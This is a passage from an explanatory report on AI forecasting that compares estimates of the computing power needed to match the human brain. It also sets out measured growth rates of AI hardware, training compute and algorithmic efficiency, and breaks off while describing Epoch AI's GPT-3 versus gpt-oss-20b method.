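minimum energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the absolute temperature and ln 2 is about 0.69. At the brain's temperature of about 310 kelvin, the minimum is 3 × 10^-21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, so it can erase at most 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

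An ordinary FLOP erases bits because it turns two numbers into one. With 8-bit numbers it erases at least 8 bits, so an ideal computer with the brain's power and temperature could perform at most 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Current designs for multiplying two 8-bit numbers also erase intermediate results, for a total of about 512 bits, which would lower the maximum to about 10^19 FLOP/s.

The ceiling rests on Landauer's minimum, which applies only to computation that erases information. In principle a computer can avoid erasing anything, for example by keeping one of the two inputs so that it can later recover the other. The brain's steps may also be very different from FLOP, and imitating one might take many FLOP. So 7 × 10^21 is a ceiling on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain only if each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit and a single FLOP can stand in for that step.

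Several of the experts Carlsmith consulted found both conditions likely, mainly because the brain wastes so much energy by this standard. One spike in the cortex uses at least ten billion times the minimum energy for one bit. The brain gets its energy from ATP molecules, each of which releases a fixed amount, about 36 times the minimum, and it uses at most about 2 × 10^20 of them per second. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP, which puts the ceiling at about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s. Dettmers's figure of about 10^21 FLOP/s would require the brain to do about five FLOP's worth of computing with every molecule. This argument about waste is more convincing than the one from the physical limit, and it barely relies on Landauer's principle.

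Merkle divided the brain's power by the energy a nerve signal actually uses instead of by a theoretical minimum. In an axon with an insulating sheath, the signal jumps between gaps in the sheath about one millimetre apart, and he calculated that each jump uses 5 × 10^-15 joules. If 10 watts are available for useful work, the brain can power 2 × 10^15 jumps per second.

To convert jumps into signals at synapses, Merkle needed the distance between synapses along a signal's path. People recognise an image in about 100 milliseconds, and each synapse delays the signal by about one millisecond, so the signal crosses at most 100 synapses. It travels about 100 millimetres in that time, which gives one synapse per millimetre and 2 × 10^15 synapse operations per second. That is within a factor of two of the top of Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^15 arriving spikes per second. The spacing is the weakest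 part of the estimate, because Merkle took one path through the visual system as typical of the whole brain.

### What communication adds

The communication method uses the brain's bandwidth, the rate at which it moves information, as evidence about its computing power. Christiano roughly estimated that the brain moves 10^11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 10^9 over longer distances. NVIDIA's V100 chip moves 10^12 bytes per second to and from its own memory and 3 × 10^11 to and from other chips. If the brain's ratio of computing power to bandwidth is about the same as the chip's, the brain performs no more than the V100's 10^14 FLOP/s.

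Comparing memory gives a very different answer. At one byte per synapse, the brain stores 10^14 to 10^15 bytes. A V100 holds about 3 × 10^10 bytes. Matching the brain's storage would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s, which together are rated at 3 × 10^17 to 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives these comparisons little weight.

The research group AI Impacts based an estimate on a standard supercomputer test, which measures how many links of a large random network a machine can follow per second. If each neuron is a point in the network and each arriving spike follows one link, the brain follows between 2 × 10^13 and 6 × 10^14 links per second. Eight top supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for every link they could follow per second. At that ratio, the brain would have 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

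This estimate is not fully independent of the synapse count, because the number of links followed is the number of spikes arriving at synapses. AI Impacts therefore repeated that count with a multiplier of 500 to 600 FLOP per spike instead of Carlsmith's 1 to 100. The multiplier comes from how engineers balanced computation and communication in a few supercomputers, and that balance has changed over time.

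### Where 10^16 comes from

The figure of 10^16 became familiar partly because several people reached it, but they did so with different inputs. After Merkle, with his 10^15 synapses and ten impulses per second, the engineer Carver Mead also gave 10^16 in 1990, although the inputs he stated, 10^16 synapses and ten pulses per second, multiply to 10^17. In 1999 Ray Kurzweil started from 100 billion neurons with 1,000 connections each and assumed 200 calculations per second at every connection:

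10^11 × 10^3 × 200 = 2 × 10^16

Kurzweil also gives this figure, as "20 million billion calculations per second", in Edge's *The Singularity*. His estimate is close to Merkle's only because he used a tenth as many synapses and 20 times the rate per synapse. With Carlsmith's firing rates of 0.1 to 1 spike per second, Kurzweil's synapse count gives 10^13 to 10^14 operations per second and Merkle's gives 10^14 to 10^15.

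By 2005 Kurzweil had a different argument for almost the same number. In Forbes' *Long Live AI* (2005), he extrapolated from models of particular brain regions and said that about 10^16 calculations per second would provide "a functional equivalent to all the regions of the brain". Lloyd Watts's program for locating sounds needed about 10^11 calculations per second to do the work of 0.1% of the brain, which implies 10^14 for the whole brain. A simulation of 10,000 neurons in the cerebellum needed 10^8, or 10^4 per neuron, which implies 10^15 for 10^11 neurons. His 10^16 is ten times the higher of these two estimates, so it is best read as a round number with a safety margin.

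Kurzweil's *Singularity is Near Appendix* also gives a figure of 10^19 calculations per second for simulating the important nonlinear behaviour of every neuron and connection. He multiplied 10^11 neurons by 10^3 connections, 10^2 transactions per second and 10^3 calculations per transaction. Without the last factor, the product is 10^16 signals per second, not calculations. It matches the number in his functional estimate by coincidence, so neither estimate confirms the other.

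### Comparing the estimates

Much of the disagreement arises because authors want the machine to match different things. Matching the brain's function means doing what the brain does by any method. Matching its signalling means keeping up with the messages between neurons. Emulation means reproducing the brain's internal processes at a chosen level of detail.

| Author | Year | Method | Operations per second | What the machine matches |
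|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merkle | 1989 | Retina, scaled by neuron count | 10^12 to 10^14 | Function |
| Moravec | 1998 | Retina, scaled by size | 10^14 | Function |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Models of brain regions, with a margin | 10^16 | Function |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Image recognition, scaled by share of the brain | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | Function |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Energy limit | at most 7 × 10^21 | Function, if each useful step erases a bit |
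| Merkle | 1989 | Energy per nerve impulse | 2 × 10^15 | Signalling |
| Merkle | 1989 | Synapses and firing rate | 10^16 | Signalling |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Neurons, connections and rate | 2 × 10^16 | Signalling |
| AI Impacts | by 2020 | Communication | 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 | Signalling |
| Carlsmith | 2020 | Synapses, spikes and learning | 10^13 to 10^17 | Signalling, in enough detail to reproduce function |
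| Kurzweil | 2005 | Nonlinear behaviour of every neuron | 10^19 | Emulation |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Groups of neurons | 10^15 | Emulation |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Network of spiking neurons | 10^18 | Emulation |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Chemistry of metabolism | 10^25 | Emulation |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | 2008 | Individual molecules | 10^43 | Emulation |

The units differ too. Moravec counted computer instructions, Merkle counted additions in one calculation and synapse operations in another, and Kurzweil counted unspecified "calculations". *Energetics of the brain and AI* warns that a processor operation may not correspond to a FLOP, so small differences between the rows mean little.

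In an informal poll at a workshop on brain emulation, attendees placed the necessary level of detail between spiking neurons and metabolism, or 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. They were not a random sample of neuroscientists. The molecular figure exceeds the energy ceiling by more than 21 orders of magnitude, but it doesn't contradict the ceiling, because simulating a physical process can take far more computing than the process itself performs.

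### Enough, minimum and equivalent

Carlsmith concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He puts the chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed at under 10%. These are personal judgements made after consulting more than 30 experts, and he warns that they may have leaned towards lower figures than other experts would.

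If 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, some possible program could do the brain's work at that speed, but a better program might need much less. Multiplying two long numbers in your head occupies a great many neurons, while a computer does it with one FLOP. The minimum for all human tasks could therefore be far below any figure in the table. Christiano expects the minimum to be closer to those figures for at least some tasks, because he thinks the brain already performs them about as efficiently as possible. So if Carlsmith is right, machines become fast enough no later than the date they reach 10^15 FLOP/s, and possibly years earlier.

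An "equivalent" is harder to define because it depends on how closely the machine must copy how the brain works. Carlsmith uses the example of the video game Donkey Kong running on an old microprocessor, the MOS 6502. Someone could reproduce the game by copying every transistor, by copying only the logic gates, or by rewriting larger parts of the chip's design, and each would take a different number of FLOP/s. Neither the game nor the brain has a single true equivalent, so he separately estimates the FLOP/s for one specific kind of model, with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse. His median for that model is also about 10^15 FLOP/s.

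Forecasters would most like to know how many FLOP/s the first human-built systems to match the brain will use. Those systems could use more than 10^15 FLOP/s even if 10^15 is enough to match the brain, because engineers may find an inefficient program long before an efficient one.

### Choosing a range

For a machine that has to do what the brain does, a reasonable target is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, with 10^15 in the middle. Most functional estimates fall inside that range, but they are too rough to narrow it. A forecaster who thinks dendrites or learning need much more computation should add a high case at 10^18 or 10^19. The energy argument makes targets above 10^21 hard to justify for this purpose. For emulation, the range should start around 10^18, and its upper end depends on which biological details turn out to matter.

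A forecast that reports probabilities must also weight the values within the range. One simple choice is a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, centred on 10^15 with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude. This puts about 68% of the probability between 10^13 and 10^17, and only about 0.1% above 10^21. Giving such high values only 0.1% is a much stronger claim than Carlsmith's "under 10%", so a cautious forecaster would widen the upper side of the curve.

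In this range, 10^16 is a moderately cautious target. It is ten times Carlsmith's central figure and a tenth of his upper one, and under the bell curve, it has a 69% chance of being enough. Emulating a network of spiking neurons would take 100 times as much, based on Sandberg and Bostrom's figures.

At the made-up combined rate of 0.5 orders of magnitude per year used earlier, choosing a target of 10^16 instead of 10^15 delays the crossing by two years. With hardware growth alone, at 0.2 orders of magnitude per year, the delay is five years, and the crossing dates for 10^13 and 10^17 are 20 years apart.

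## Measuring the growth of raw hardware

The examples so far have used a made-up hardware growth rate of 0.2 orders of magnitude per year. That is close to the real rate for a single chip, but much too slow for the largest data centre. Epoch AI tracks several kinds of hardware growth on a dashboard dated 5 November 2026. The table combines those figures with two other Epoch AI rates, one for single chips from *What you need to know about AI chips* and one for the record data centre.

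| What grows | Factor per year | OOM per year | What it helps to project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed of one AI chip | 1.6 since 2015 | 0.20 | A machine with one chip |
| Peak performance per dollar | 1.49 since 2023 | 0.17 | What a fixed budget buys |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold in a quarter | 2.5 since 2024 | 0.40 | The capacity the whole industry adds |
| Computing power of the largest data centre | 3.3 since August 2024 | 0.52 | The fastest single site |
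| Total FLOP in the largest training runs | 5 since 2020 | 0.70 | How much training a developer can do |

Making a machine 1,000 times faster would take 17 years at the growth rate for performance per dollar and just over four at the rate for training compute. Applying the rate for training compute, which isn't a speed, to a 1,000-dollar computer would therefore give a date 13 years too early.

### The speed of a single chip

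The most detailed account of chip speed is *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* by Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) at MIT. It collects the specifications of 102 data-centre GPUs that NVIDIA released from the mid-2000s to 2025, and fits an exponential curve to each specification.

| Specification | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit FLOP/s | 62% | 1.43 years |
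| 32-bit FLOP/s | 51% | 1.67 years |
| 64-bit FLOP/s | 20% to 40% | 2.05 to 3.79 years |
| Memory capacity | 23% | 3.29 years |
| Memory bandwidth | 23% | 3.41 years |
| Launch price | 15% | 5.03 years |

The 16-bit figure is close to Epoch AI's factor of 1.6, but it includes a large one-time gain. Before 2016 NVIDIA's chips had no hardware for 16-bit arithmetic, so the study uses their 32-bit speeds for those years. NVIDIA then added 16-bit hardware, followed in 2017 by Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply small blocks of numbers at once. The first version performed 64 multiplications and 64 additions per clock cycle. Together these changes made 16-bit arithmetic about ten times faster.

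Growth of 62% a year multiplies speed by about 6,000 over 18 years. Without the tenfold jump from Tensor Cores, growth would be roughly 43% a year. Del Sozzo and colleagues have good reason to include the jump, because Tensor Cores take up chip area that ordinary cores could have used, so the two belong in one series. Earlier Epoch AI studies, which treated them separately and covered a wider mix of devices, found growth of 36% a year.

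Chips have also become bigger. *The Exponential Compute Ramp* (Suleyman, 2026) lists 16-bit speeds of 312 trillion FLOP/s for NVIDIA's A100 in 2020, 989 trillion for the H100 in 2022 and 2,250 trillion for the B200 in 2024, which is growth of 64% a year. But the B200 is two large pieces of silicon joined together, and each piece is only 14% faster than an H100. Most of the gain from the H100 to the B200 therefore came from using twice as much silicon, which the buyer has to pay for. For most projections, this makes performance per dollar a better guide than speed per chip.

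### How lower precision raises the numbers

Arithmetic on shorter numbers needs smaller circuits and less memory, so halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers to 16, then to 8 and sometimes 4. Those three halvings make a chip's headline speed roughly eight times higher without any improvement in manufacturing. Developers benefit from the extra speed if their models still work at the lower precision. But a growth rate that compares 16-bit operations in one year with 4-bit operations in another is misleading, because part of the increase comes from the lower precision.

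"Huang's law", named after NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang, includes gains from lower numerical precision and sparsity. In its 2024 version, AI computing power per chip rose 1,000-fold in eight years, from 19 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 trillion sparse 4-bit FLOP/s on the B200. Going from 16 bits to 4 accounts for a factor of four, and the sparse rating for another two. Without these, the increase is about 130-fold, or 1.8 times a year instead of 2.4.

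More careful sources can have the same problem. Epoch AI says the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar as the P100, at about six times the price. At 16 bits, the H100 is 52 times as fast as the P100, so it does only about nine times as much computation per dollar. The figure of 17 fits the H100's 8-bit speed.

For its main price-performance estimate, Epoch AI corrects for this by counting bit-operations:

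bit-operations per second = peak operations per second × bits per number

An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and about twice as many at 8 bits. Multiplying each rate by its bit width gives 1.6 × 10^16 bit-operations per second in both cases, so switching from 16 to 8 bits does not register as hardware growth. US export controls on AI chips use the same formula, under the name Total Processing Performance.

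The correction works only if halving the bits exactly doubles the speed, but on newer chips it can more than double it. The Rubin GPU is rated at 6.4 × 10^16 bit-operations per second at 16 bits but 1.4 × 10^17 at 8 or 4 bits. Del Sozzo and colleagues list NVIDIA's B300 at 4,500 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers and 14,000 trillion with 4-bit numbers, a threefold difference. Anyone who needs 16-bit arithmetic will therefore get less speed than the trend in bit-operations suggests.

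The speed of NVIDIA's best chips on high-precision (64-bit) arithmetic peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has since fallen, because AI companies have little use for it. None of the headline growth rates would therefore apply to a detailed brain simulation that needed 64-bit numbers.

### What a dollar buys

Epoch AI measures price-performance by dividing the total bit-operations per second of all the AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers paid for them. Each chip is therefore weighted by its share of spending. The data cover 24 kinds of chip over the 12 quarters of 2023 to 2025, with prices in constant 2025 dollars. A dollar bought about 5.6 × 10^11 bit-operations per second at the start and 1.4 × 10^12 at the end. The fitted growth rate is 49% a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%.

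The data cover only three years, and almost all of the improvement came in one step. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell generation. The fitted curve is sensitive to the timing of that step. Comparing only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40% a year.

The average also depends on who is buying. Google's TPU v6e offers 3.6 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, more than twice the average, but Epoch AI prices it at roughly what Google pays its manufacturing partners. An outside customer would probably pay more. Among NVIDIA's chips, a GB200 bought in late 2025 provided 2.2 times as many bit-operations per second per dollar as an H100 bought in early 2023, which is growth of 33% a year. Replacing the GB200 with the newer GB300 in this comparison raises the growth rate to 47%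 a year, though much of the GB300's extra speed is probably in 4-bit arithmetic, as with the closely related B300.

These prices also give a starting level for a projection. At its 2025 price of 26,000 dollars, an H100 provides about 3.8 × 10^10 FLOP/s per dollar at 16 bits. A GB200 provides about 6.7 × 10^10, so 1,000 dollars' worth of one provides roughly 7 × 10^13 FLOP/s. These figures are peak speeds, and the prices cover only the chip and its module, not the rest of the server or the electricity.

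Longer records suggest somewhat slower growth. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit performance per dollar rose by 41% a year, without adjusting for inflation, although they found prices for only about two thirds of their chips. Epoch AI's overview of AI chips, updated on 18 November 2026, gives a doubling time of about 2.5 years since the early 2010s, or 32% growth a year. It describes Blackwell as a continuation of that pattern. So the dashboard's 49% may reflect one good product generation more than a lasting acceleration.

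Older estimates varied even more. Epoch AI compared 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021 and found that 32-bit performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years, or every 2.07 years for those that machine-learning researchers used. Other estimates ranged from 1.5 to 4.4 years, depending on the processors and the precision. These studies are mainly useful for judging past forecasts, because they include many graphics cards that have little to do with today's AI chips.

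Most of the recent evidence points to growth of 1.3 to 1.5 times a year. At those rates, a 1,000-fold improvement takes 17 to 26 years.

### Total sales and the largest site

A forecast for the whole industry depends on the number of chips as well as their quality. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, down from roughly six in 2023, when companies rushed to buy H100s after the release of ChatGPT. Growth may have slowed further since, but the evidence is not statistically significant. The data do not include NVIDIA's new Rubin chips, because the company had recorded no sales of them by July 2026.

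Most of this growth also comes from higher spending. In Epoch AI's price data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose from 22 billion dollars in early 2024 to 60 billion in late 2025, a growth factor of about 1.8 per year. Multiplying that by 1.49 gives 2.6, close to the measured 2.5.

Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the total stock of chips has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The stock grew faster than recent quarterly sales because it started small and then received the huge additions of 2023. If sales keep growing at 2.5 times a year, growth in the stock will settle at that rate. A forecast of how much computing exists in the world should therefore start from the stock rather than quarterly sales, but not assume that the stock will keep growing by 3.3 times a year.

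The fastest single site has grown at a similar pace, though here the reason is that companies have put more chips in one place. The first Colossus data centre set the record in September 2024 with about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and its successor, Colossus 2 in Memphis, now holds it with 1.5 million. According to Epoch AI, the record has doubled about every seven months.

Construction plans suggest slower growth. The largest site Epoch AI expects by January 2028 is Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100-equivalents, which would be growth of about 2.2 times a year from November 2026. Two more doublings at the recent pace would instead give 6 million.

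Growth is also slower over a longer record. In a study of more than 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025, Epoch AI found that the performance of the leading systems grew by a factor of 2.5 each year while their hardware cost doubled. A projection for the largest site could reasonably use an annual growth factor from 2.2 to 3.3, so a 1,000-fold increase would take from under six to almost nine years.

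### Why training compute grows fastest

Epoch AI's training figure follows language models that were among the five largest by training compute when they came out. Their compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a 90% confidence interval of four to six. The cost of training has grown 3.5 times a year. If each dollar also buys 1.49 times as much computing every year, the two multiply to

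3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

In orders of magnitude this is 0.54 + 0.17 = 0.71 per year, so spending accounts for about three quarters of the growth.

The match is less exact than it appears because the price-performance figure begins three years later than the training figure. Using an older Epoch AI estimate of 1.35 for price-performance gives a growth factor of 4.7 for training compute, which fits just as well and raises spending's share of the growth to about 80%. With either estimate, most of the growth in training compute comes from developers spending more, and a developer with a fixed budget would not get that part of the growth.

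The length of training runs has also grown by about 1.4 times a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. The growth in spending already includes this, because keeping the same chips busy for twice as long costs about twice as much. Multiplying 5.2 by 1.4 would therefore count the longer runs twice. Dividing 3.5 by 1.4 gives 2.5, the yearly growth in the value of the hardware that a developer uses at one time.

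| Source of growth | Factor per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More hardware at once, by value | 2.5 | 56% |
| Better performance per dollar | 1.49 | 24% |
| Longer runs | 1.4 | 20% |

Epoch AI attributes a larger share of the growth, about a third, to longer training runs, but its estimate starts in 2018. Only the factors in the first two rows make the machine itself faster. Together they multiply its speed by about 3.7 a year, which is close to the growth rate of the largest data centre.

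The contribution from longer runs is likely to end soon, because a developer who waits can start with better chips and better algorithms. Suppose these improve together by a factor of g each year and the developer wants the most effective compute by a fixed date. Starting earlier gives the run more time, and starting later gives it better technology. The best compromise is a run that lasts

1 / ln(g) years

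With Epoch AI's estimates of yearly growth factors, 1.35 for hardware and 3 for algorithms, g is 4.05 and the best length for a training run is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI reports the same length and expects the largest runs to reach it around 2027, with a 90% interval of 2025 to 2029. After that, training compute would grow by a factor of about 3.7 a year instead of 5.2, unless developers add hardware faster.

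More recent spending figures show no slowdown yet. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. These figures include running models for customers, so they cannot replace the estimate for training costs. Both companies' spending is growing much faster than total spending on chips, so they are taking a larger share of the supply. As Epoch AI points out, that share can't keep rising indefinitely, and growth at the top companies would then depend more on global chip production.

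### From peak speed to useful speed

All of these series use peak ratings. If chips always achieved 40% of their peak, a projection would start lower but grow at the same rate. The growth rate is wrong only if the achieved share changes over time, and memory is the main reason to expect it to change.

| Chip | 16-bit peak, trillion FLOP/s | Memory bandwidth, trillion bytes per second | Operations per byte needed to reach the peak |
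|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 312 | 2 | 156 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 3.35 | 295 |
| B200 (2024) | 2,250 | 8 | 281 |

Suleyman, the source of these figures, compares a chip short of data to an office full of people with calculators who keep waiting for someone to hand them numbers. A chip's speed at writing text for a single user depends on its bandwidth, so that speed rose by only 41% a year from the A100 to the B200, compared with 64% for the peak. But the gap did not widen in every generation, because the B200 needs slightly fewer operations per byte than the H100.

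Memory appears to have improved much more slowly per dollar than FLOP/s. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that a dollar bought only 8% more bandwidth and 9% more memory capacity each year, before adjusting for inflation. At 8% growth, bandwidth per dollar doubles in about nine years, while 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled in about two. If memory is the main bottleneck in simulating a brain, as Zanichelli and colleagues argue, the cost of such a simulation will fall far more slowly than a projection based on FLOP/s suggests.

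Lower precision gives a real speedup here. An 8-bit parameter takes half as many bytes as a 16-bit one, so the chip can fetch twice as many parameters per second from the same memory. Text generation for one user can then run up to twice as fast.

Speed on real work can grow faster or slower than peak speed. Suleyman reports that training BERT, an early language model, took 167 minutes on eight V100s and 5.5 minutes on eight H100s. That is 30 times faster, although the H100's 16-bit peak is only about eight times the V100's. Better software and faster connections between chips probably explain much of the difference. Eight of the newer GB200s took 3.4 minutes, only 1.6 times faster than the H100s, despite having more than twice the peak speed.

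Speed grows more slowly than the number of chips, because chips that share a job spend time exchanging data. In the same test, 256 H100s were 16.5 times as fast as eight, although there were 32 times as many. BERT is a small model, and larger ones divide more easily among many chips. Still, the capacity of a site with 1.5 million H100-equivalents is the sum of its chips' ratings, and the site may not be able to apply all of it to one task.

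Counting FLOP/s can also understate progress. In *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, Li (2026) introduces an index for Epoch AI that includes memory and communication between chips as well as arithmetic. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that, by this measure, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew only 2.6-fold. The index is tuned to today's AI agents, which read and write long texts, so its growth rate would not apply to a brain simulation or any other program that uses memory differently.

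## Measuring the growth of algorithmic efficiency

The other trend in a brain-parity projection is the algorithmic efficiency gain, A. Researchers have to infer it from the training compute and performance of past models. They have two main ways of doing this, and the resulting estimates range from less than 2-fold to about 60-fold a year.

### Following the least compute that reaches a fixed level

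The simpler method picks a level of performance and follows the smallest amount of training compute that reaches it. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, used it on programs that recognise images:

1. They chose the accuracy of AlexNet, the 2012 program that set off the current wave of interest in neural networks. Its five best guesses included the right label for 79.1% of the test photographs.
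2. They found how much training later designs needed to match that accuracy, mostly by training them from scratch.
3. For each design, they multiplied the FLOP per image by the number of images and by the number of passes through them.
4. They noted the lowest total so far at each date and measured how fast it fell.

By 2019, the most efficient model needed 44 times less training compute than AlexNet to reach AlexNet's accuracy. The compute needed had halved about every 16 months, so efficiency grew by a factor of 1.7 a year. The 2019 model, EfficientNet-b0, needed 22 times fewer passes through the images than AlexNet and half as many FLOP per pass. These two figures rely on training details that its designers supplied. GoogLeNet, an earlier record holder, used more FLOP per pass than AlexNet but was still 4.3 times more efficient because it needed far fewer passes.

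Small choices affect the measured gain. AlexNet came within 0.3 percentage points of its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if its designers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold instead of 44-fold. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls the size of each training step, which often made a design look two to four times more efficient at reaching AlexNet's accuracy without meaningfully changing the design's final accuracy.

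The choice of task matters more. In machine translation, a 2017 model matched one from 2014 with 61 times less compute, or about four times less each year. The compute needed to run an image classifier fell 18-fold in five years, close to the rate for training.

The measured growth rate depends most on the level of performance required. An early design can reach an easy target with modest extra compute, so later designs save little, but it might need an enormous amount to reach a hard one. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu illustrate this in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* with a statistical model of image classifiers. The compute needed for 60% accuracy, slightly below AlexNet's on their stricter measure, halves every 7.7 months. For 88%, near the best results of the time, it halves every 20 days.

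### Fitting a scaling law with a time term

The second method uses all the models in a dataset instead of only the record holders. It starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, data or compute, and adds a term for the date. A simple version is

S = k × ln(C) + m × (Y − Y0) + c

Here S is the model's score and C is its physical training compute. The slope k is how much the score rises when ln(C) increases by one. Y is the year of release, Y0 is the reference year, m is how much the score rises per year at constant compute, and c is a constant.

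A model released a year later can reach the same score with less compute, as long as k × ln(C) falls by no more than m. The compute needed therefore falls by a factor of exp(m/k) each year, and the efficiency gain since the reference year is

A = exp(m × (Y − Y0) / k)

If k and m are both 0.2, for example, efficiency grows by a factor of exp(1), or 2.7, each year. Because k is in the exponent, a small error in it can change the result a lot. If k were 0.1, the same data would imply growth by a factor of 7.4 each year.

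Erdil and Besiroglu fitted a more elaborate formula of this kind to over 100 image classifiers. They found that better algorithms halved the required compute every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.6 to 25 months. This halving time is shorter than Hernandez and Brown's 16 months, partly because AlexNet's accuracy is an easy target by later standards.

The best-known estimate for language models comes from the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. They collected over 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023, on Wikipedia articles and on a standard collection of text called the Penn Treebank. Their formula is

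L = P / N_eff^a + Q / D_eff^b

L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. N_eff and D_eff are the model's effective parameters and effective data, as before. The exponents a and b set how quickly the loss falls as N_eff and D_eff grow, and P and Q are constants for each benchmark.

The paper's preferred version of the formula gives a halving time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means efficiency grew 2.7-fold per year, with an interval of 1.8 to 6.3. Pooling the ten versions that predicted best, out of about 90 tried, gives a similar halving time of 7.8 months but a much wider interval of 1.5 to 17.6 months. Epoch AI later recalculated the interval for the yearly growth factor with updated data and got 1.5 to 64.

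A fitted formula averages over many levels of performance, so researchers don't have to choose a single level. But it needs a lot of data and assumes a form of scaling law that is unlikely to be exactly right, according to *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024). It can also imply gains that nobody has observed. Extending the language-model trend from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold improvement in efficiency, but no pair of models in the dataset shows even a 10,000-fold one. Ho and colleagues warn that their result is not good evidence that very small models could match much larger ones by combining every modern technique.

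### Later estimates

Newer studies measure broader abilities than predicting text. Models soon reach the top of any single benchmark, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) first combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale that can compare old models with new ones. The scale assigns a capability to each model and a difficulty to each benchmark. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it.

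They then estimated k and m separately. For k, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, because these share algorithms and data and differ mainly in compute. Only three families had enough data, all from Meta: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1. Their average slope was 0.168. At the frontier of capability, the part of the score that compute did not explain rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly gain is

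exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The slope is the least reliable part of the estimate. Using only LLaMA 2 to estimate it gives growth of a factor of 4 a year, while using only LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. Estimating k from all the models with known compute lowers the result to about 3, and fitting k and m together, as in the simple formula above, raises it to 20. The team also tracked the least compute used to reach each of ten capability levels, which gave growth factors from 2 to 400 a year, with a median of about 10.

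Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a different measure of capability, how long people take to do the tasks that AI agents can complete. Epoch AI lists their estimate of efficiency growth as a factor of 3 a year, with an interval of 2 to 40.

The highest widely discussed estimates are Aaron Scher's, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. Scher scored models from 2023 to 2025 on the Intelligence Index, a combined benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. At each of several capability levels, he drew a line through the models that had reached it with less compute than any before them. The compute needed to reach a level falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year on an average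 that gives more weight to the levels he trusted more. His overall estimate is 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200.

In February 2026 Anson Ho, the first author of both the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed this evidence for Epoch AI. His best guess was that algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of 10 a year for all training compute, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50. He added that his estimate might change from day to day.

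| Estimate | What it covers | Factor per year | OOM per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | Image classifiers at AlexNet's level | 1.7 | 0.23 |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, 2022 | Image classifiers | 2.5 (1.4 to 10) | 0.40 |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Language models, pretraining only | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.3) | 0.43 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | AI agents | 3 (2 to 40) | 0.48 |
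| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | Language models on 38 benchmarks | 6 (1 to 50) | 0.77 |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | All training, a personal judgement | 10 (2 to 50) | 1.0 |
| Scher, 2025 | Catching up with an existing capability | 16 to 60 | 1.2 to 1.8 |

### An estimate from two models

OpenAI released GPT-3 in mid-2020 and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, about 5.2 years later. The two took about the same amount of compute to train, but gpt-oss-20b does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects. Epoch AI uses the pair to estimate the growth in efficiency:

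1. Plot MMLU scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's ordinary GPT models, leaving out those that reason at length before answering.
2. Read off how much compute such a model would need to match gpt-oss-20b's score.
3. Divide that by the compute gpt-oss-20b actually used. The ratio is the total efficiency gain, A.
4. Convert it to a yearly factor by taking A^(1/5.2).

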